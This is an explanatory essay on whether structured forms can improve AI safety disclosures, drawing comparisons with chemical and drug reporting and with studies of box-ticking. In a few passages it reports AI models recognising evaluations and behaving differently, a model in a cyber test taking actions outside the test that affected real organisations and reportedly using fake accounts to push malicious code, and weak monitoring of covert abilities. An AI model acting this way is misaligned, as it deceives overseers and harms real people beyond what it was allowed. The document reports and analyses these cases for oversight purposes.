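| STREAM asks for | Anthropic's account of the VCT |
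|---|---|
| The threat the test is relevant to | Known biological weapons |
| A result that would rule the dangerous ability in or out | A "notable" score, which does neither |
| A sample question and response | Not given |
| The number of questions | Not given |
| The type of question | Multiple choice, with images |
| The exact version of the model | Ambiguous |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | A 95% confidence interval, but no number of runs |
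| Who the human experts were | Not given |
| An overall conclusion linked to the evidence | The model may have crossed the lower of two thresholds |

Anthropic refers readers to earlier system cards for details of its tests, and those cards may fill some of the gaps. But readers shouldn't need three PDFs to interpret one score, and a required field could at least link to the right page.

Most of these items would suit fields, because the answer is a number, a version or a type. STREAM's last group of questions mainly requires reasoning, such as what evidence would show that the conclusion is wrong and whether people involved disagreed about the results. A form could record that a disagreement existed, but explaining what it was about takes a paragraph.

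Like Evaluation Cards, STREAM covers only how well developers report a test, not how good the test is. Detailed answers would still help experts recognise a worthless test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, also asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and the context of use it should inform.

Some of the details are dangerous to publish. STREAM recommends giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that body's statement in the public report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, sorts information by audience in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025). Task examples, study limitations and the main findings can be public, fully specified threat models go to trusted networks, and specific weaknesses of a model stay private. A schema could set an audience for each field and still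 show the public that a restricted entry exists and who has read it.

### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

The solvent's LD50 and the model's 0.58 each come from a test on a named product, but some differences between them would remain even with better forms.

Unlike a solvent's toxicity, a model's score depends on the testers' skill, because better prompts, more computing time or access to tools can raise it. A high score therefore shows that the model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing out a model's abilities is called elicitation, and guidance on it is still new. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers how to choose, run and debug automated tests, including how to conduct elicitation experiments, but describes the field as "broad and rapidly evolving". The document is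 still far from being a numbered guideline that every laboratory follows.

A solvent also behaves the same in a laboratory as in a factory, whereas a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI also found more signs that the new model knew it was being evaluated, according to the system card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A record with only the rate of improper actions would show an improvement, but some or all of it may come from the model being better at recognising simulations.

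A field for test awareness would not be enough either. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that this earlier model did better on a measure of how often it mentioned being tested. But further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. The measure could therefore keep improving even as models got better at recognizing tests.

The same uncertainty affects one of the most serious test results of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. A field could hold "21%", but that figure doesn't measure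 the risk from an ordinary session with a safeguarded model. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of being tested, and a lower percentage is consistent with both explanations.

Incident counts can mislead even when they are correct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed, then searched about 481 million more broadly chosen transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Dividing incidents by transcripts gives a rate of 1 in 47,000 for the first search and 1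 in 120 million for the last. This 2,500-fold drop doesn't show that the models became safer, because most of the transcripts in the last search came from work that had nothing to do with hacking.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

An entry can pass all four tests and still measure the wrong thing. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) gives their suggested yardstick as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

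perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and n is the number of tokens. A model that gave each of these tokens a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower values mean better predictions.

Perplexity has an agreed formula and needs no human graders, and a second party with access to the model's probabilities could recalculate it. It needs to be reported with some conditions, including which text the model predicted and how it divided the text into tokens. For example, two models could give a page the same overall probability but have perplexities of 16 and 4, because the first divides the page into 500 tokens and the second into 1,000. Calculating perplexity per character instead of per token would remove this difference.

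Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. If he is right, a company could stay within the limit while its model became much better at breaking into computers. A perplexity field would then help readers compare how well models predict text, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which models are too dangerous.

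### Threshold classifications

A solvent's LD50 determines its hazard category for acute toxicity, but no formula converts a VCT score into a risk category. Anthropic's lower biological and chemical threshold, CB-1, is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, is the ability to stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Weaknesses including poor strategic judgement and a lack of new ideas had kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 and no better on several of those weaknesses.

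The GHS also relies on expert judgement for some hazards, such as cancer, but the whole chemical industry shares one set of definitions. AI companies write their own, and these change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. "CB-2: no" could mean something different before and after the update, even for the same model.

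A yes-or-no field would also hide the difference between a model that has crossed a threshold and one that is only treated as if it had. Anthropic treats its models as having CB-1 abilities partly because it cannot say with full confidence whether they do. A form should have separate options for "crossed", "treated as crossed" and "not crossed". Otherwise a developer that applies safeguards early would appear to have a more dangerous model than a competitor that waits for proof.

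Outsiders can dispute a classification but cannot recalculate it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's judgement about automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. More precise fields would not have resolved that disagreement.

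A classification is still worth a field because the decision determines which safeguards a developer applies, and regulators can hold the developer to it. The field should include the version of the definition used and a link to the reasons for the classification.

### Safeguards in place

Anthropic lists five protections against biological misuse: software that blocks dangerous exchanges, controls on who can get exemptions, rewards for people who report flaws, rapid responses to successful attacks, and security against theft of the model weights. A form could have a tick box for each, but a ticked box for "blocks dangerous exchanges" would not show whether the filter stops 99% of them or 9%.

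Outsiders can measure some of this. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 biology prompts, some that a model should refuse for general users and others that it should answer. It needs both sets, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous prompts. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows how quickly the results can change:

| Model | Measure | Earlier | Later |
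|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless or borderline prompts answered | 37.3% (29 October) | 56.7% (5 November) |
| Grok 4.7 | Dangerous prompts refused | 88.5% (early October) | About 80% (early November) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Dangerous prompts refused | 46% | 74% |

SecureBio attributes the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to filters around the models rather than the models themselves. A system card that was accurate in September can therefore be out of date in November, even though the model's name and weights are the same. Anthropic had described Opus 5.5's safeguards as similar to those on Fable 5.1. That description could stay true while the company adjusted both sets of safeguards, so readers would not learn of the change from it. Anthropic sometimes announces such changes. In August it cut the number of times Fable 5 blocked biology requests by about 85%, mainly to reduce false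 alarms, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

Safeguards also vary between products built on the same model. Mythos 5 handled conversations about suicide worse than earlier models in some respects, and Anthropic dealt with much of the problem by changing the instructions the model receives on Anthropic's own website, claude.ai. The entry should therefore name the product and the date, and give refusal rates for a named test.

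Measures that protect a model's weights from theft are poorly suited to a detailed public field, because outsiders usually cannot test them and a precise description would help thieves. Giving the auditor's name and the date of the last audit would be safer than describing the measures and more informative than a ticked box.

### The argument that the remaining risk is acceptable

Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long, and its argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. Numbered claims look easy to turn into fields. Claim 3, for example, is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Each of its four supporting claims is weaker. In two of them the misalignment is "unlikely", and in the other two it is "somewhat unlikely". The evidence for these four claims comes from experience with earlier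 models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the models in question, and Anthropic's tests.

Several weak reasons can support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail together. Suppose two checks each miss a dangerous model one time in five. If their errors are independent, both will miss it one time in 25. If they fail in the same cases, such as when the model recognises a test, both will miss it one time in five. A form could store all five judgements without the reasoning that connects them, and then nobody could tell whether their errors were independent. Other parts of the report contain even less that fits into fields. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the report's arguments about automated research and about biological and chemical weapons as less formalised.

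METR's October review shows how a shared rating can conceal disagreement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A risk-level field would record "low" for both Anthropic and METR and omit their reasons, which matter because limited ability is no longer reassuring once the company builds a more capable model.

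The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't judge the undisclosed evidence, but they can see which parts of the conclusion depend on it.

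### What more structure would add

Fields can make documents easier to compare even where the argument has to be made in prose. One of OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6.2 measures whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes this test and two others that he had not seen before. None of the three is among the biology tests in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1. If developers filled in a common list of tests, with "not run" as an option, readers could quickly see where two developers had measured the same thing. Scores on different tests would still not be comparable, but the list might encourage developers to run at least one test in common.

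Another way to compare companies is to have the same assessor examine them all. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This approach can account for differences that a form would miss, but only if the companies give the assessor access.

Fields would also expose small changes that readers overlook. After publishing its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed the wording of a commitment from "all future models" above a certain level of capability to "all future frontier models". It listed the edit in the card's changelog and explained that the new wording matched the original commitment. The changelog also lists a test score that changed from 70.7% to 70.6%. The two edits look equally minor in a list, but one extra word can exempt a model from a commitment, while a tenth of a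 percentage point hardly ever matters. If the commitment had its own field, software could alert readers whenever it changed. Existing trackers have to compare whole documents, and ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) flagged an update to the GPT-5.5 card that had only replaced some links to blog posts.

The most useful structure for a risk argument may be a short record that points into the prose. One for Anthropic's misalignment argument could look like this:

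| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Risk of catastrophic harm: low |
| Previous conclusion | Very low |
| Reason for the change | Greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| Date the assessment covers | 15 July 2026 |
| A main assumption | Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities (Claim 1) |
| Stated limitation | Those abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes |
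| Outside review | METR agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of the models' limited abilities |
| Information withheld | Examples that affected METR's view of the monitoring |

When a developer releases a model with stronger covert abilities, a regulator could search records like this one for every risk assessment that assumes such abilities are weak, and ask the developers to defend those assessments again. Nobody should use the record itself to decide whether an assessment's argument is sound. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had somewhat stronger covert abilities than its earlier models, and explained in prose why it did not think they raised the risk. A regulator with such a record would know which claim to reread first.

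## Why structured forms invite box-ticking and what reduces it

Developers could put a good deal of information about AI risk into fields, but they could also box-tick, which means filling in a form so that it passes without giving the information the form is meant to collect. Box-ticking is often the easiest option for the filer, and it does not require lying.

### When an empty entry pays

Testers got Larch, the imaginary shopping assistant, to reveal another customer's address in 37 of 1,000 attempts. If a new rule added a field for privacy test results, the developer could enter that figure or write "We test extensively for privacy risks". A shop would learn almost nothing from the second answer.

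The specific entry costs the developer the work of collecting and checking the result (c) and the liability it creates, such as lawsuits and lost customers (d). The vague entry costs something only if somebody catches it. If q is the chance of that and L is the loss that follows, the specific entry is cheaper when:

c + d < q × L

Suppose c is $20,000, d is $30,000 and L is $100,000. The specific entry then costs $50,000, so it is cheaper than the vague one only if q exceeds 50%. A regulator that catches one vague entry in three would not change this developer's behaviour.

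If the developer can correct the entry and resubmit, L is only the 50 it would have paid anyway plus the cost of the delay. If the delay costs 5, L is 55 and q must exceed 50/55, or 91%. If the delay costs nothing, the developer has no reason to be specific the first time, even if detection is certain. L reaches 100 only if the developer also faces a fine or some other loss of about 50.

Sometimes d, the expected loss from answering honestly, outweighs everything else, as when an honest list of training data would invite copyright lawsuits. Filings under AB 2013 are unsurprisingly vague, since the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation. If naming its sources would add $1 million to a developer's expected copyright costs, a court would have to count at least 400 violations for the penalties for omitting them to match that amount.

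But d can also be negative. A developer whose assistant leaked no addresses in 1,000 attempts would gladly publish the result, because it helps sell the product. If only developers with good results publish numbers, those numbers will make the industry look safer than it is.

Few people who fill in forms weigh the fine against the chance of being caught, and many try to comply regardless. Some write vague entries because they don't know what would count as a good one. A bigger fine won't help them much, but a clearer field or a worked example might.

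### Four routes to an empty entry

Each route in the table has already produced empty or unhelpful entries in chemical or drug disclosures.

| Route | Why filers take it | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A check that tests only presence | Any text passes, so q is close to zero | "Not available" as a chemical's name in a registration dossier |
| Stock phrases | Picking a sentence from a list is quicker than finding out whether it applies | Standard reasons for data waivers in IUCLID |
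| Text copied from an earlier document | The text is ready and was correct for another product | The graphite exposure limit on data sheets for carbon nanotubes |
| Excess warnings | Leaving a risk out creates liability, and adding one costs almost nothing | The drug label with 525 adverse events |

Copying is sometimes legitimate, so a rule against it has to exempt facts that carry over from one product to another. Companies that register the same chemical share their toxicity studies, but ECHA forbids them to copy the lead registrant's data on composition, because each company's product may contain different impurities. Similarly, a company that adapts an open AI model could copy the original model card's description of the architecture, but it should not copy the safety results, because further training can change how the model behaves.

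Filers can also protect themselves by warning too much, which reverses the usual incentive to write less. Shen and colleagues give the example of an American food labeling rule on sesame, which led companies to report it as an ingredient more often because they were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting. An AI developer could do the same by warning that its model "may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful output". This warning would cover nearly any incident but wouldn't help anyone choose between models.

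### Theories of why disclosure fails

A filer has little to fear from inspectors who examine the wrong thing. Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* describes "an explosion of auditing activity" in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, as audits spread from finance to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power worries that audits can reassure people without establishing much about the work itself, partly because auditors find procedures and records easier to examine.

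The first European inspections of safety data sheets, in which inspectors looked for sixteen headings, are a good example of box-ticking. ECHA's compliance checks are not, because its experts read the studies and made companies carry out missing tests. Checking is more likely to become box-ticking when the inspector has only the paperwork to look at.

Fung, Graham and Weil are more optimistic. According to The American Prospect's review of *Full Disclosure*, they set several conditions for disclosure to work. The problem must come from a gap that information can close, people must be able to agree on a measure, and users need "the will, capacity, and cognitive tools" to make better choices. Los Angeles restaurant grades meet all of these conditions, but most AI safety documents lack at least an agreed measure.

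Users who act on disclosures also raise L, even without an inspector. If hospitals refused to buy prediction software with a vague entry on validation, vendors would lose sales by being vague. But disclosure systems need maintenance. Fung and colleagues observed in 2002 that some improve over time while others "stagnate or degenerate into costly paperwork exercises".

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argues that failure is inherent in mandated disclosure, because lawmakers, disclosers and readers all have to succeed at a series of difficult tasks. It describes how disclosers obey the letter of a rule but not its spirit. One unit of a Michigan hospital, for example, used a single consent statement for all its procedures and gave it to patients just before the procedure. Most failures to disclose don't injure anyone enough to provoke a lawsuit, so disclosers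 run little risk by doing this (in the model, both q and L are low).

Their examples also include honest difficulties. Following the guidelines for just ten chronic illnesses would take more time than family doctors have for all their patients, so doctors have to neglect something. Many readers also misunderstand standard terms, even though software can compare them reliably. European guidelines use "common" for side effects that affect 1% to 10% of people taking a medicine, but patients in one study took it to mean about 45% on average, and doctors about 25%.

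Ben-Shahar and Schneider later expanded the argument into a book, and The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015) introduced a series of responses to it. In *TMI?*, Bubb (2015) accepts much of their case, including the point that each new disclosure takes attention away from earlier ones, but rejects a general presumption against disclosure and wants researchers to test which kinds work. Calorie counts on Starbucks menus cut the average calories per purchase by 6%, although customers' knowledge of the counts did not measurably improve. One study estimated that graphic warnings on Canadian cigarette packets reduced the share of people who smoke by 12% to 20%.

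Those disclosures are short and in front of people at the moment of choice, so their success is weak evidence about how well a 200-page system card would work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism of readers only partly applies to AI documents, because it mainly concerns ordinary people facing an unfamiliar decision, while regulators, researchers and purchasing teams read AI documents as part of their jobs. Shen and colleagues recommend designing data disclosures for intermediaries like these, who can then explain them to the public. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism of disclosers applies much better, because a company has the same reasons to be vague whoever the reader is.

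### A randomised trial of a checklist

Most evidence on forms comes from comparing different companies or periods, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the form. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports a rare experiment, known as IICARus. It tested a checklist based on the ARRIVE guidelines for reporting animal research. Many journals endorse ARRIVE, but authors often leave out details such as how they assigned animals to groups.

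Between March and June 2015, the journal PLOS ONE randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts to its normal process or to a request for a completed checklist. Authors in the checklist group had to give the page where they covered each item. The journal told them by email that their manuscript could not advance without the checklist, but if they didn't send one, staff reminded them once and then let the manuscript through. Nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts.

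The journal accepted 672 of the papers, 340 from the normal process and 332 from the checklist group. Two trained reviewers, who did not know which group a paper belonged to, scored each one on 38 items, and a third settled disagreements.

| Result | Normal process | Checklist group |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that met every item | 0% | 0% |
| Median share of relevant items met | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| Animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting | 52.1% | 74.1% |
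| Whether the authors assigned animals at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Whether the people measuring results knew each animal's group | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Median days in the editorial office | 6 | 9 |

Only one of the 38 items, living conditions, improved significantly. Authors in the checklist group filled in the form but mostly left their papers as they were. The poor result doesn't come from authors ignoring the request, because 301 of the 332 whose papers the journal accepted had returned a checklist.

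The pattern partly fits the incentive model. Authors can add the room temperature quickly and without embarrassment, but admitting that the people measuring the results knew which animals had received the drug makes a study look weak. The increase for random assignment fits less well, though Hair and colleagues did not test it for statistical significance. Confusion may also have played a part. Trained reviewers agreed on whether a paper specified its unit of analysis no more often than expected by chance, so authors probably found the item unclear too.

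Meeting all 38 items was a very demanding target. The trial was designed to detect large improvements in single items, such as a rise from 30% to 50%, and could have missed smaller ones. It also tested only a checklist that nobody verified. Other studies found that reporting improved at Nature journals after they made a checklist compulsory, with editors substantially involved. Those studies compared papers from before and after the change, so something else may have caused the improvement, but the contrast suggests that the editors' work mattered more than the form.

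*Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found the same weakness on a much smaller scale. Of 250 animal studies published in 2018, three included a checklist. There were mismatches between the checklists and the papers, and some important information on animal welfare was missing or marked "not relevant".

### Writing for software

Making documents easier for software to read can also change what people write. American companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors increasingly use programs to analyse them. According to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), automated downloads of these reports grew from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads.

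*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies that expected more automated readers formatted their reports better, for instance by tagging tables so that software could recognise them. They also changed their wording. In 2011, two researchers published a list of words that sound negative in finance, and investors began using it to measure the tone of reports. After that, companies with many automated readers used fewer words from the list, relative to similar words that were not on it. The study found no such change for words from an older, general-purpose Harvard dictionary.

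The effect is modest. A one standard deviation increase in the share of automated downloads went with a fall of 0.1 percentage points in listed words, or about 50 words in a report of 50,000. The study is observational, but better business results would not easily explain the timing of the change or the contrast between the two dictionaries. A company can replace a listed word with an unlisted one even if its finances have not changed. Cao and colleagues warn that this kind of feedback can lead to manipulation as well as better communication.

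An AI developer could similarly earn the label "detailed" from the AI Transparency Atlas's software by writing three paragraphs about jailbreaks without giving a success rate. A required number is harder to improve through wording, though the developer may still be able to choose an easier test.

### Documentation written by language models

Language models now let developers fill in every section of a model card in minutes. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how good such cards are, using 2,541 models and datasets. For each one, they combined the research paper, the code repository and the Hugging Face page into a reference card. They then had ten language models each write a card from the paper alone. Three other language models scored a sample of these cards from 1 to 5. The table shows scores for four of the ten, for model cards only.

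| Writer | Share of the reference card's fields it filled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79% | 4.51 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 3.96 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22% | 4.32 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 13% | 3.32 |

A completeness check would score Gemma's cards much higher than GPT-5 Mini's, although the judges found what GPT-5 Mini wrote more accurate. The estimated cost of the best writer was less than a quarter of GPT-5 Mini's. A score of 3 means the core facts are right with minor imprecisions, so even the weakest writer in the table usually got the main facts right.

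The scores give a rough ranking and shouldn't be read as error rates. Two of the judges barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.10, and language models generated the reference cards, though human annotators assessed the quality of a sample of 100. The models tested are also well behind current ones, which probably make fewer mistakes and miss fewer facts.

Better models do not make up for missing information. To build the reference cards, Zhang and colleagues had three smaller models draft each field separately. The drafts were especially similar for fields such as ethical considerations, mostly because the sources contained little on the subject and the models filled the gap with similar placeholder text. Agreement between models can therefore be a sign that the sources lacked the information. Zhang and colleagues want people to treat generated cards as preliminary drafts and review them.

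In the incentive model, c is the cost of both finding a fact and writing it down. If Larch's developer already has the test result in its files, a language model might cut c from 20 to 2. The specific entry then costs 32 instead of 50, and the developer will write it once q exceeds 32%. But if nobody has run the test and it would cost 200, the specific entry costs 230, which is more than the 100 the developer would lose even if it were certain to be caught.

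Language models also lower q by making empty entries harder to spot. An official can recognise "not available" at a glance, but has to read a fluent paragraph about Larch's commitment to privacy to find that it contains no result. Officials can raise q by using language models to read every entry and flag those without a number. There is no good evidence yet on which effect is larger.

### How well the remedies work

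Of the ways to reduce box-ticking, review by people who can reject an entry has the strongest evidence, especially when rejection has consequences for the filer. The evidence for the other remedies is weaker, and much of it comes from settings where several things changed at once.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled audits | Raises q | Fairly strong when auditors read the content |
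| Checks across fields | Raises q cheaply | Plausible, with little measurement of results |
| Required reasons for missing data | Makes an empty entry harder to write | Moderate, if somebody reads the reasons |
| Penalties | Raises L | Moderate for getting documents published, weak for their quality |
| Feedback from users | Raises q and helps willing filers | Moderate, but observational |
| Fewer fields | Lowers c and lets auditors read more closely | Indirect |

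**Sampled audits.** ECHA staff found a problem in a fifth of the dossiers they checked manually. Hair and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which using reporting guidelines during peer review improved the final manuscripts. But if a regulator audits only a small sample, the penalty must be large. If it audits 10% of documents and its auditors recognise 80% of vague entries, q is 8%. Larch's developer would then have to face a loss of more than 625, instead of 100, for the specific entry to be the better choice. Auditors can reduce the loss required by concentrating on the entries most open to abuse, as ECHA does.

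Audits also have to continue when budgets are cut. According to Shen and colleagues, the two US agencies responsible for food labels stopped using random samples to verify them after samples in 1994 showed how often the labels misstated vitamin content. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading food labels.

Software can compare fields and catch contradictions, such as a model card that claims support for 40 languages but lists safety tests only in English. People may have to judge the harder cases. For example, when a company waives a chemical test because of a result elsewhere in its dossier, ECHA's staff check that the result is there. Such checks can't detect a document that is consistently wrong, and language models are good at making documents consistent.

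**Required reasons for missing data.** ECHA accepts a waiver only for reasons the law allows, and it increasingly asks for details that an official can verify. A company waiting for a study that ECHA ordered must quote the decision number. If the study will be late, the laboratory must explain why and say when it will finish. In June 2023, after rulings by its Board of Appeal, ECHA stopped accepting a company's own safety assessment as grounds for skipping certain environmental tests.

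An AI form could work similarly. A developer that selects "not tested" for child safety might have to choose between "the model cannot produce this kind of output", "tests planned" and "other", then give evidence, a date or an explanation. If nobody read the answers, "other" would soon become a stock answer like "not available".

The threat of EU fines seems to have got training summaries published but done less to improve their content, since the summaries don't name websites. Shen and colleagues want penalties in proportion to the violation and a single agency with enough staff to impose them. Severely penalising only omissions could encourage excess warnings like those on drug labels, so a regulator would also need to penalise entries too vague to use.

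Lowering d can work as well as raising L. If Larch's developer could give the details of its tests to a regulator in confidence and publish only the leak rate, it would risk less by answering honestly. The public would then depend on the regulator to read those details.

People who need information that a form leaves out can ask for it, as Italy's regional centres do when side-effect reports are incomplete and as the Foundation Model Transparency Index did with AI companies. Disclosure was fuller in both cases, though neither was an experiment. This remedy also depends on how much whoever fills in the form needs the person asking. A hospital can insist on an answer before it signs a contract, but a novelist who suspects that a company used her book usually can't.

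Using fewer fields can reduce box-ticking. Hair and colleagues recommend starting with a small number of the most important items and making sure assessors agree on how to judge them. An official with an hour for each document can spend two minutes on each of 30 fields or ten minutes on each of six. Ten minutes may be enough to open the test report and compare the numbers. Denmark's short form for patients shows that a simple form can produce well-documented reports, though it is only one case. The risk is choosing the wrong six fields, because filers tend to leave out whatever the form has no field for, as trial sponsors did with the number of people assessed for eligibility.
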